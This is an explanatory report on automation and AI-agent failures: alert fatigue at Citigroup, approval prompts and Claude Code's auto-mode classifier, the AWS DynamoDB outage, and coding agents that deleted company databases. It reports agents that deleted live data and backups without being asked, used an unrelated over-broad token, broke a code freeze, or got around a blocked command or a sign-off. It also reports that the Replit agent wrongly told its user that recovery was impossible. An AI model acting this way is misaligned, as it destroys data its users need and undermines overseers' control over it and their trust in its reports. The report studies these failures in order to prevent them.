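The team that normally watched the bank's own orders in CitiSmart was on scheduled leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the mistake reached the market, it handed this work to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, CitiSmart put 284 alerts on that desk's monitoring screen, one for each order above $25 million. The PRA found that the screen visibly linked the alerts to a single desk and trader.

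The covering desk did not escalate the alerts. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, telephoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. They learned that Citigroup had caused the fall only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

Another team watched for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it received from CitiSmart, hiding most of the order's value. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 35 minutes after the selling began and 20 minutes after it had stopped. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

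The trader found the error at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The bank's risk system should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. Detecting the error therefore took about ten minutes from the first sales, and stopping the order took another three and a half because the trader needed several attempts to cancel it.

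### Why people dismiss warnings

An invented example shows why traders might stop reading warnings. Suppose 1 order in 5,000 is wrong, and the system flags every wrong order and about 10% of correct ones. Out of 5,000 orders, it flags the 1 wrong order and about 500 correct ones, so only about 1 warning in 500 is right.

A trader who enters 50 orders a day would see five warnings a day, but a real one only about once in 100 working days. Dismissing every warning would be correct 99.8% of the time. If a proper check takes one minute, the trader would spend more than eight hours on checks to catch one mistake. The bank should be willing to pay for those eight hours if the mistake could cost $48 million. But after months of only false alarms, and with the market moving, the trader may skip the check.

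The system in this example needs fewer false alarms, not greater sensitivity, because it already catches every wrong order. If it warned about 1% of correct orders, 1 warning in 51 would be right. At 0.1%, 1 in 6 would be right, and a trader would have good reason to read the warnings.

Turning the same warning into a hard limit would block 500 correct orders for every wrong one, and the desk could not work. A hard limit therefore has to be set at a level that correct orders almost never reach, like the $4 billion limit in New York.

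Hard limits also fail if nobody maintains them. In January 2021, a software bug at Citigroup switched off a check for duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the bank's router generated more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second, and the exchange spotted the abnormal activity. On another Citigroup system, traders could raise their own maximum trade size, which made the limit little stronger than a warning. They changed it about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, though only 31 of those changes were increases.

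### Do approval steps for AI agents fare better?

An approval step should be stronger than a warning, but approving usually takes one click, and people can do it as automatically as they dismiss a warning. Most of the available data on this concerns Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that when the company introduced an alternative in March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval before every file change and command by default.

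Users approve 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires planting some among the requests.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

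The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also defending a product decision to replace human approvals with an automatic check. The 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to how developers behave on their own projects. The decline during sessions is more informative because the testers had equally little at stake throughout, though those who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest.

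Many experienced users stop approving individual actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often: in about 9% of its turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

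Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but interruptions are weak evidence that people prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People also have to interrupt quickly enough to prevent harm, and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took only about nine seconds.

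These figures come from one company and mostly from one product, used overwhelmingly for software work. Claude itself classified the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules kept researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations.

### Replacing the person with an automatic check

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI model reviews the riskier actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. The model caught 89% of the planted commands in the testers' sessions, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 of the commands it missed, and neither caught the other 110.

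There is less evidence on real mistakes. Anthropic tested the check on 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not consented to overwriting the project's history.

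The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, far below the 10% in the trading example. A false alarm also takes less human attention, since the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

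Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He thinks the most advanced models are very good at getting through firewalls when their instructions seem credible, so he wants to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This would be a hard limit that doesn't depend on a person or a model recognising the danger in time.

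### When an approval step is worth having

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and users can compare a plan with what they asked for. Users must have rejected some plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they feared damage, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

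Approval steps are easiest to justify just before an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 agent actions sampled from its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude judged the actions from limited context. If it held for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a person would have to review eight of them instead of all 1,000. The testers' attention had faded after 50 approvals.

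Making requests rare is not enough, because testers missed five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The wording probably matters too. Citigroup's confirmation box showed the correct total but nothing to compare it with. A more specific message might have read, "You entered 58 million. This will sell $196 billion of shares." The bank could also have asked the trader to retype the intended dollar value, or required a colleague to approve any basket above $100 million. For an agent, the request should describe the effect, such as "delete the customer database and all its backups", because a person may not recognise it in a line of code.

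The agent must also have no way to bypass the approval step. At Amazon, an agent reportedly bypassed a required sign-off. Even though auto mode is the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

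## Amazon Web Services, October 2025: how one automation fault spread

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power, storage and databases to other companies. In October 2025, it had a fault that engineers took two hours and 37 minutes to repair. Unlike the selling at Citigroup, which ended when the order was cancelled, the disruption at AWS continued for almost 12 hours after the repair because other systems had failed during the fault and could not recover by themselves.

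The fault lay in software that looks after the network addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. This software was automation, not an AI agent. Early speculation did blame "rogue AI", as The Friday Deploy's *Demystifying the postmortem from Monday's AWS outage* recalls, but the cause that AWS published was an ordinary programming fault. (A separate AWS interruption that December did involve an AI tool.)

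Most of the times below come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025). Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the fault further in a talk that December. Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

### Why AWS automated its addresses

Computers connect to each other by numerical address. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a service's name into such an address, much as a phone's contact list turns a name into a number. To use DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name and receives the address of a load balancer, a machine that shares incoming requests among many servers. If the lookup returns no address, the program can't connect, even if the database is working.

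DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region. Their DNS records need changing whenever AWS adds servers, hardware fails or too much traffic goes to one place, and AWS says that services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of these records. Staff could not keep up with that by hand, so AWS divided the work between two programs:

- The Planner checks the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, a file that lists which of them should receive traffic and how much.
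- The Enactor copies the latest plan into the DNS records.

Three copies of the Enactor do the same work in three separate groups of data centres. If one group loses power, the copies in the other two can carry on.

### The race between two Enactors

A *race condition* is a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Suppose a hotel clerk checks that a room is free, takes a long phone call and then hands a guest the key. If a colleague gives the room to someone else during the call, the clerk's check is out of date and two guests end up with the same room.

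Something similar happened at AWS shortly before midnight, Pacific time, on 19 October. The plan numbers here are ones Howard made up for his talk:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use. It is.
2. Enactor A has to wait. Only one Enactor at a time should change an address, so each must first obtain a lock, a record naming the Enactor whose turn it is. Enactor A finds the lock taken several times in a row and waits after each attempt.
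3. The Planner keeps producing plans, and Enactor B applies plan 145 to every address.
4. Enactor B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. Enactor A finally obtains the lock and applies plan 110 to DynamoDB's main address, overwriting plan 145. It does not repeat the check from step 1.
6. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The main address now leads to a plan that no longer exists, and lookups return nothing.

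Engineers had expected delays, but not one so long that a plan would be ready for deletion by the time an Enactor applied it. Repeating the check just before step 5 would have made the race much less likely. Combining the check and the change into a single operation, with no gap between them, would have ruled out the overwriting.

### Why the automation could not repair the record

The Enactors install new plans all the time, so the next one should have filled the empty record within moments. Howard said the outage would then have been large but short. But a safety feature blocked new plans. Whenever an Enactor changes the main address, it also saves the previous plan in a "rollback record" so that staff can quickly return to it. If either step fails, neither takes effect. After the deletion there was no previous plan to save, and the code could not handle that. All three Enactors ran the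 same code, so none of them could install another plan.

*DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!*, from the programming newsletter Computer Enhance, complains that AWS explained the race at length but this second fault in only a sentence. It argues that straightforward code would have copied the old name into the rollback record, whether or not anything still existed under that name, and then installed the new plan. It also points out that deleting the record by hand would have caused the same outage without any race.

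This is a good objection. Fixing the race removes one way the record can become empty, but an Enactor that can't recover from an empty record remains dangerous whatever the cause. The second fault is also the more useful one for a deployer to look for. A test team can't list every rare sequence of events in advance, but it can delete the record on a practice system and see whether the automation restores it.

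People noticed the outage at once. According to Kazuya's transcript, hundreds of alarms went off for the one team responsible, and the one that pointed directly to the cause got lost among the rest. Engineers identified the DNS record as the source after 50 minutes. Howard also said that sorting through the alarms took 15 minutes, which may refer to only part of that time. Unlike Knight Capital, where nobody treated the error messages as alarms, AWS had too many alarms, and Howard warned against adding another after every incident.

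The repair took another hour and 47 minutes. The DNS records had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed the tired engineers. Many of their repair tools also relied on a working Enactor, so they fixed some of the tools first. They restored the addresses at 2:25 am, and the last customers could connect by 2:40, once their own systems had discarded the stored answer that DynamoDB had no address.

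### From the database to customers' services

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's main address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS record as the source |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the record; the system that manages physical servers jams |
| 4:14 am | Engineers slow incoming work and begin restarting that system |
| 5:28 am | New servers start to launch again, but many lack a network connection |
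| 5:30 am | Some load balancers begin to fail |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects the load balancer problem |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic removal of load balancer capacity |
| 10:36 am | New servers receive their network settings at normal speed |
| 11:23 am | Engineers start lifting the limits on requests |
| 1:50 pm | Server launches are fully back to normal |
| 2:20 pm | AWS's stated end of the event |

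The failure spread first to EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers. Virtual servers already running stayed up. EC2 starts new ones only on physical machines that have a current "lease", a registration that a management system renews every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so while that database was unreachable, leases gradually expired across the region. EC2 could not start new virtual servers on machines whose leases had expired.

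The fault then spread to load balancers. AWS runs regular health checks on them and on the servers behind them, and removes any that fail. When launches resumed at 5:28, the checking system brought new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines therefore alternately failed and passed their checks, and AWS's automation kept removing them and putting them back. This switching overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks, which triggered a stronger response that took a load balancer's capacity in a whole group of data centres out of service.

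The load balancers' automatic system for removing broken machines was now removing working ones. Monitoring detected this after 82 minutes, and engineers switched off the automatic removal two hours and 44 minutes later. That brought the healthy machines back and ended the extra connection errors.

Other AWS services depended on all three. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 141 AWS services were affected. Lambda, which runs customers' code on request, mostly recovered when the database did, then lost capacity again at 7:04 because of the failed health checks. At companies that ran their call centres on Amazon Connect, some callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in.

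Some systems outside the region also depended on it. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, had a defect that made it contact Northern Virginia to check certain logins, so customers worldwide could not run queries with those logins for about an hour and a half. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information then returned invalid answers, which locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to work without that system if it failed to respond, but not if it gave invalid answers.

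The outage stopped apps and websites from working for the public. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* lists Slack, Zoom, Snapchat, Signal, and the banks Lloyds and Halifax. Reporter.gr's *Παγκόσμια αναστάτωση από βλάβη στην AWS*, citing CNBC, adds that some airline passengers could not find their bookings or check in, and that Amazon warehouse workers said they were sent on breaks because internal systems were down.

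### Why recovery took longer than the repair

When DynamoDB came back at 2:25, the management system tried to renew the leases on all the physical machines at once. There were so many machines that requests expired before the system could complete them. It put those requests back in the queue, which made the queue longer and caused more requests to expire.

An example with invented numbers shows how this becomes permanent. Suppose the system can process 1,000 lease requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. Normally 600 arrive each minute, and all succeed. After an outage, 20,000 machines request a lease at once. Assume for simplicity that no other requests arrive and that expired requests stay in the queue until the system processes them.

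| Minutes after the database returns | Requests in the queue | Leases granted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 15 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 60,000 | 5,000 |

The system grants 5,000 leases in the first five minutes. The other 15,000 requests expire, and 15,000 new ones join the queue behind them. From then on, every request has expired by the time the system reaches it, so the system runs at full speed without granting any more leases. Waiting does not help, even though the database is working and the system has more than enough capacity for a normal day.

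Researchers call this a *metastable failure*, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes as a temporary failure whose effect persists after its cause has gone. Retries are a common reason. A program that gets no answer usually tries again, which helps if a message was lost but makes things worse if the server is overloaded. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, in which retries sustained more than half of the incidents. The same study found that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures.

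Engineers usually have to reduce the load well below normal or clear the queue. In the invented example, emptying the queue and admitting 800 requests a minute would supply the remaining 15,000 machines in about 19 minutes. From 4:14, AWS's engineers did both, restricting incoming work and restarting parts of the management system, which emptied those parts' queues. By 5:28 every machine had a lease. The engineers had first spent almost two hours trying other measures. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and they were trying to avoid making matters worse, which Knight's staff had done.

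Clearing one queue then overloaded the next system. The delayed network settings all had to be sent out at once, and by 6:21 the system that sends them was falling behind. New servers started but could not communicate, which made the health checks unreliable. Clearing this second backlog took until 10:36.

The limits on requests also caused disruption. Customers who tried to launch a server during the morning often got an error for exceeding the request limit, and AWS did not begin to relax the limits until 11:23. Refusing some requests was still better than accepting them all and completing none. AWS could limit Lambda requests more selectively, holding back jobs that could wait in a queue and giving the remaining capacity to requests where a customer's program was waiting for an immediate reply.

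### What AWS switched off and changed

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors in every region because the same race condition could have happened in any of them. It finished at 5:38 am, almost six hours after the outage began. Switching them off was safe because DNS keeps returning the last addresses it was given. DynamoDB could not easily add capacity in the meantime, but AWS plans its capacity weeks or months ahead. Few systems can be stopped with so little disruption, but when operators know in advance that stopping one is harmless, they have much less to decide during an emergency.

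AWS had fixed the race condition by 22 October, installed the fix in a first region by the 24th and turned the automation back on everywhere by the 28th. Ordinary tests might run a million times without producing the timing that triggered the fault, so the team built a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that lets a computer check every possible sequence of events. According to Howard, the original design was correct, but the code had diverged from it over the years.

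In its summary, AWS also announced changes to the systems that failed later:

- a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail;
- a test of how the lease system recovers, in addition to the existing tests of how it copes with heavy use;
- a limit on new work in the network settings system that depends on the length of its queue.

The load balancer change is a hard limit of the kind Knight and Citigroup's London desk lacked, and it does not depend on the health checks being right. The queue limit also has precedents. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies the same kind of overload in servers for AI language models, describes an engineer who capped the queue at 150 requests after a load test showed retries adding 35% to the traffic.

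None of these changes stops a single bad plan from affecting a whole region. AWS is dividing DynamoDB into "cells", separate copies that each serve some of the customers and have their own DNS automation. Such separation helped in May 2026, when a data centre in Northern Virginia overheated. ITPro reports that the fault affected only one of the region's six availability zones (groups of data centres). Customers such as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase still had hours of trouble. Housing data centres in separate buildings contains a fire or a cooling failure, but not a faulty instruction that applies to all of them.

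### Does the automation prevent more outages than it causes?

AWS would plausibly have far more outages without automation. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* makes a similar argument, saying that automation caused this outage and made recovery harder but normally keeps AWS running. People make mistakes too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2017) explains that in February 2017 an employee following an approved procedure entered part of a command incorrectly and removed many more servers than intended, which disabled much of AWS's storage service.

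One mistake by a person and one by a program are not enough to show which is safer, and public data can't show it either. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) examined 189 incidents involving automation from the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 incident reports, and found that people had to step in to resolve 75% of them. That is a good reason to keep skilled staff, but it doesn't show how often automation prevents trouble, because a failure that software fixes unnoticed never becomes an incident report. AWS promises public summaries only for failures with broad and significant effects. Near misses also go largely unreported, partly because they are harder to detect and can harm a company's reputation, according to InfoQ's coverage of an earlier VOID report.

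AWS itself could test the claim. It would need to know how often manual DNS changes go wrong compared with automated ones, and how often the automation had steered traffic away from failed hardware before customers noticed. If it introduced the automation in different regions at different times, it could compare each region's outages before and after. It should count customer hours lost, because the number of outages could mislead. Suppose manual upkeep caused a 20-minute outage every month, and automation caused a 14.5-hour outage every five years. Customers would lose about 3 hours a year with automation and 4 with manual upkeep. An online shop might still prefer the monthly outages, because it can recover more easily from losing 20 minutes of sales than from losing a day's.

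After AWS switched off the automation, DynamoDB managed without it for at least two days everywhere and up to eight days in some regions. This is weak evidence in the other direction, because a week is too short to contain many serious hardware failures and AWS had spare capacity.

Even if the reply is correct, it justifies having the automation, but not running it so fast or without a check against empty records. Howard said that most of the new plans came from added capacity or routine shifts in traffic, which could have taken hours, and that with fewer plans the race would never have come to light. AWS has considered a slow lane for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies, but staff would rarely use the fast lane and might discover that it was broken only when they needed it.

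## PocketOS and Replit: coding agents that deleted company databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The deletion took about nine seconds, so nobody had time to limit the damage, whereas engineers had hours to do so during the AWS outage. PocketOS's losses depended on what the agent could reach and whether a copy of the data survived elsewhere.

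### How one request deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS rented storage from a cloud provider called Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the coding tool Cursor, whose agent was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post he wrote the next day, describes this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a credential that did not match.
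2. It set about fixing the problem by deleting a volume, a storage area on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. For this it needed a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume.
5. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it.

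PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete storage.

Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it instructions, ran any request with a valid token, whether it came from an agent or an ordinary script. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately.

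This difference had already caught at least one other customer by surprise. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how the customer used the same API command on 13 April to delete one of two volumes and picked the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

### What PocketOS lost, and for how long

Published accounts differ on the date, the data and the recovery. The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database gives the same date. An ABC News report by Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, gives the date as Saturday 25 April, the day Crane posted about it.

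When Crane wrote his post, the newest backup he could use was three months old. PocketOS had restored it, so its customers could work again, but every booking made since the backup was missing. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment service, was still billing newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

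PocketOS's recent data was missing for about two days before Railway restored it. Crane has confirmed the restoration, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April. Leib dates it to Sunday the 26th, possibly because of a difference in time zones. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, misleadingly refers to a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Thirty hours is roughly how long Crane had been waiting for an answer from Railway when he wrote.

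Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said publicly that the recovery took 30 minutes, counting from when they got in touch with each other. Crane had tagged Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the two days was spent reaching someone who could restore the data.

They also disagreed about the backups. Crane said Railway kept them in the same volume as the database, and quoted its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab said the deletion only made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. He did not say which kind Railway used. In either case, PocketOS could not see the copy or restore it without help. The employee who answered antjanlaban did not mention disaster backups, so a Railway customer could hardly have planned on having one.

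### Replit: a code freeze and a wrong answer about recovery

A similar deletion happened nine months earlier on Replit, a service where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing on the live system should change, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

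When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent wrongly told him that rollback would not work in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post of 18 July 2025 reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work." The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the service had backups and a one-click restore.

Masad promised separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss a project but not alter it. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database Replit manages for an app, and it reads live data from a read-only copy.

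The agent has one remaining way to affect live data, which is through publishing. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user try them on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. There is a hard limit on the agent's direct access to the live database, but changes made through publishing need only approval.

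### DataTalks.Club: a deletion the user let through

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code and Terraform, a program that sets up and removes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a "state file", a list of everything it manages. He describes what went wrong in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

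Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated the live system as if it did not exist and began building a duplicate. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he also told the agent not to touch the live system.

He then copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. Terraform's list now described the live system. When the agent proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list, Grigorev let it run because he thought it would clear up the duplicates. The command deleted the servers, the network, a database with two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic backups. AWS found a copy he could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the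 deletion.

Grigorev could have stopped the command and knew roughly what it did, but he did not know what was on the list. Claude Code had recommended keeping the new project separate from the old one, but he declined so he could save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

These deletions continued with models newer than those of early 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in July, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had confused a live database with a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

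### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a hard limit

Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, and Crane's project included written safety rules. In each case the model received the instruction as text, along with other input such as the task, the code and the error messages, and generated its next action from all of it. An instruction makes some actions less likely, but no separate mechanism checks the action against it. Lemkin's freeze did not disable the agent's connection to the database.

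With a permission check, by contrast, Railway's server checks the token before accepting a request. If the token does not allow deletions, the server refuses every deletion, however the agent interpreted its task.

Even a very reliable instruction can fail often enough to matter. Suppose a rule against deleting data prevents 999 of every 1,000 damaging deletions that a company's agents would otherwise make. If they would otherwise make 20 a day, the company should still expect one about every 50 days. The rule is well worth having, but it can't be the only protection for data the company must not lose.

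The wording of a rule can also leave gaps. The agent at PocketOS later quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover it. A person would probably see that the same caution applied, but a company cannot count on a model to always extend the rule that way.

Blocking particular commands is stronger protection than a written rule, though an agent may find another way to do the same thing. Grigorev describes a post he saw about a user who blocked the standard command for deleting files. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reportedly wrote a short program that deleted them instead. To prevent the deletion at PocketOS, a filter would have had to detect that an ordinary-looking web request would delete a database.

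### Why an agent's "confession" does not establish the cause

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent first quoted a rule against guessing, then listed its errors: it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing." Many news reports repeated it.

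But the model produced this reply in the same way as any other text. It generated a plausible answer from the conversation, which included the command, the result and a question from an angry user. It had no record of the internal computation that led to the command. People write apologies that admit guessing and carelessness, so a model trained on human writing can produce one whether or not it describes what happened. The Replit agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty is equally weak evidence that anything like panic took place.

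Some statements in a confession can be checked. If the agent writes that nobody asked it to delete the volume, Crane can check this by reading the conversation. But logs can't be used to confirm that the agent assumed the deletion would stay within the test environment. In the PocketOS reply, the agent also claimed to have violated "every principle", although the git rule it quoted did not cover the deletion.

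Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, a much simpler question than how it had reasoned. Lemkin relied on its answer at first. If he had not found out that rollback worked, he might have abandoned recoverable data or started re-entering it by hand. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent. After a deletion, the database provider is the one to ask about recovery.

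To find the cause, an investigator would start with the record of which files the agent opened, what the error message contained, and what the agent received from Railway. The investigator could then rerun the agent from the same starting point, changing one thing at a time and running each version many times, since one run of each would prove little. If the agent deletes the volume in 8 of 100 runs with the original error message and in none with a clearer one, the message probably contributed.

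Provider logs help only if they identify who or what made each request. When an agent uses a token that people and scripts also use, the log may show whose token it was but not what sent the request. Giving each agent its own token solves this, and also lets the company cancel that token without interrupting anything else.

### Narrow permissions and separate environments

For each request, a server has to decide whether the token is genuine and whether it permits this particular operation. PocketOS's token was genuine, and it permitted almost everything. For managing test domains, a suitable token would have had these limits:

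- **Operations:** add or remove a domain, and nothing else.
- **Environment:** the test environment only.
- **Project:** the one the agent is working on.
- **Lifetime:** one hour, so that a copy left in a file soon becomes useless.

With that token, the request to delete the volume would have failed, and the agent would have received an error.

Crane complained that every Railway token gave unlimited access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could choose a token for a whole account, a workspace (a shared area for a team), or a single project and environment. PocketOS had the widest type. He conceded that Railway's screens did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path led to a token with more access than the work required.

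Crane was wrong about narrower tokens, but he had a point about restricting operations. As Abdelwahab describes them, none of those three token types limits the holder to a particular kind of operation. If PocketOS had managed its domains with a token limited to one project's live environment, that token might still have been able to delete the live database. Railway does offer finer permissions through another method, intended for outside apps that act for a user.

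Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a dedicated service with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to chosen projects. An agent connected this way could still use an old token if one is left in a file on the machine, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. The customer also has to delete old tokens, or run the agent in an isolated workspace that contains none.

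Separate environments need separate credentials for the same reason. Labelling one database "test" and another "live" gives no protection if one token opens both. Replit handles this by setting a different database address in each environment. The same code connects to the development database while the agent works on it and to the live one after publication, so the programmer does not have to remember to switch.

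Full separation takes money and effort. Grigorev says he would use separate cloud accounts for testing and live use if he had a team, but considers this excessive for one person. He gave the new project its own Terraform setup in the same AWS account, and now runs Terraform commands himself after reading the plan. He accepts that some risk remains. This seems reasonable for a site that holds homework, but a company whose customers cannot hand over a car without its database should probably pay for more separation.

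### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, the provider marks data as deleted and hides it, then erases it later. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted on its website already did. It also delays deleting their backups. PocketOS would probably still have had an outage under this system, but Crane could have ended it himself instead of waiting for Railway.

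The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice. If an agent deletes a little-used archive at 6 pm on a Friday and the delay is 48 hours, the data is gone at 6 pm on Sunday, before anyone comes back to work. Replit keeps a removed database for seven days, which would cover a weekend but not a two-week holiday.

AWS offers a setting that blocks the deletion of a database, and Grigorev has turned it on. He points out that someone with command-line access can turn it off. An agent with the same access could do so too. The setting prevents accidents, but it is a hard limit only if the agent's credential cannot change it.

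Delaying the deletion of a volume does not protect against commands that erase the data inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway's forum for help after a database command erased a business's bookings, customers and financial records. The customer hoped for the same rescue as PocketOS. According to the accepted answer, the PocketOS safeguards did not apply because the volume was intact, and Railway could not reverse individual database commands. Recovery would have required an earlier backup.

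### Backups that the same credential cannot reach

Grigorev relied on the backups AWS made every night at 2 am, and did not know that deleting the database would delete them too. He now also exports copies to separate storage that Terraform does not manage and that keeps earlier versions of each file.

He also tests the backups. At about 3 am each day, a program creates a database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that the data is readable. It then shuts that database down and keeps it until the next day's replaces it, so a recent copy is ready to use. The process takes 20 to 30 minutes.

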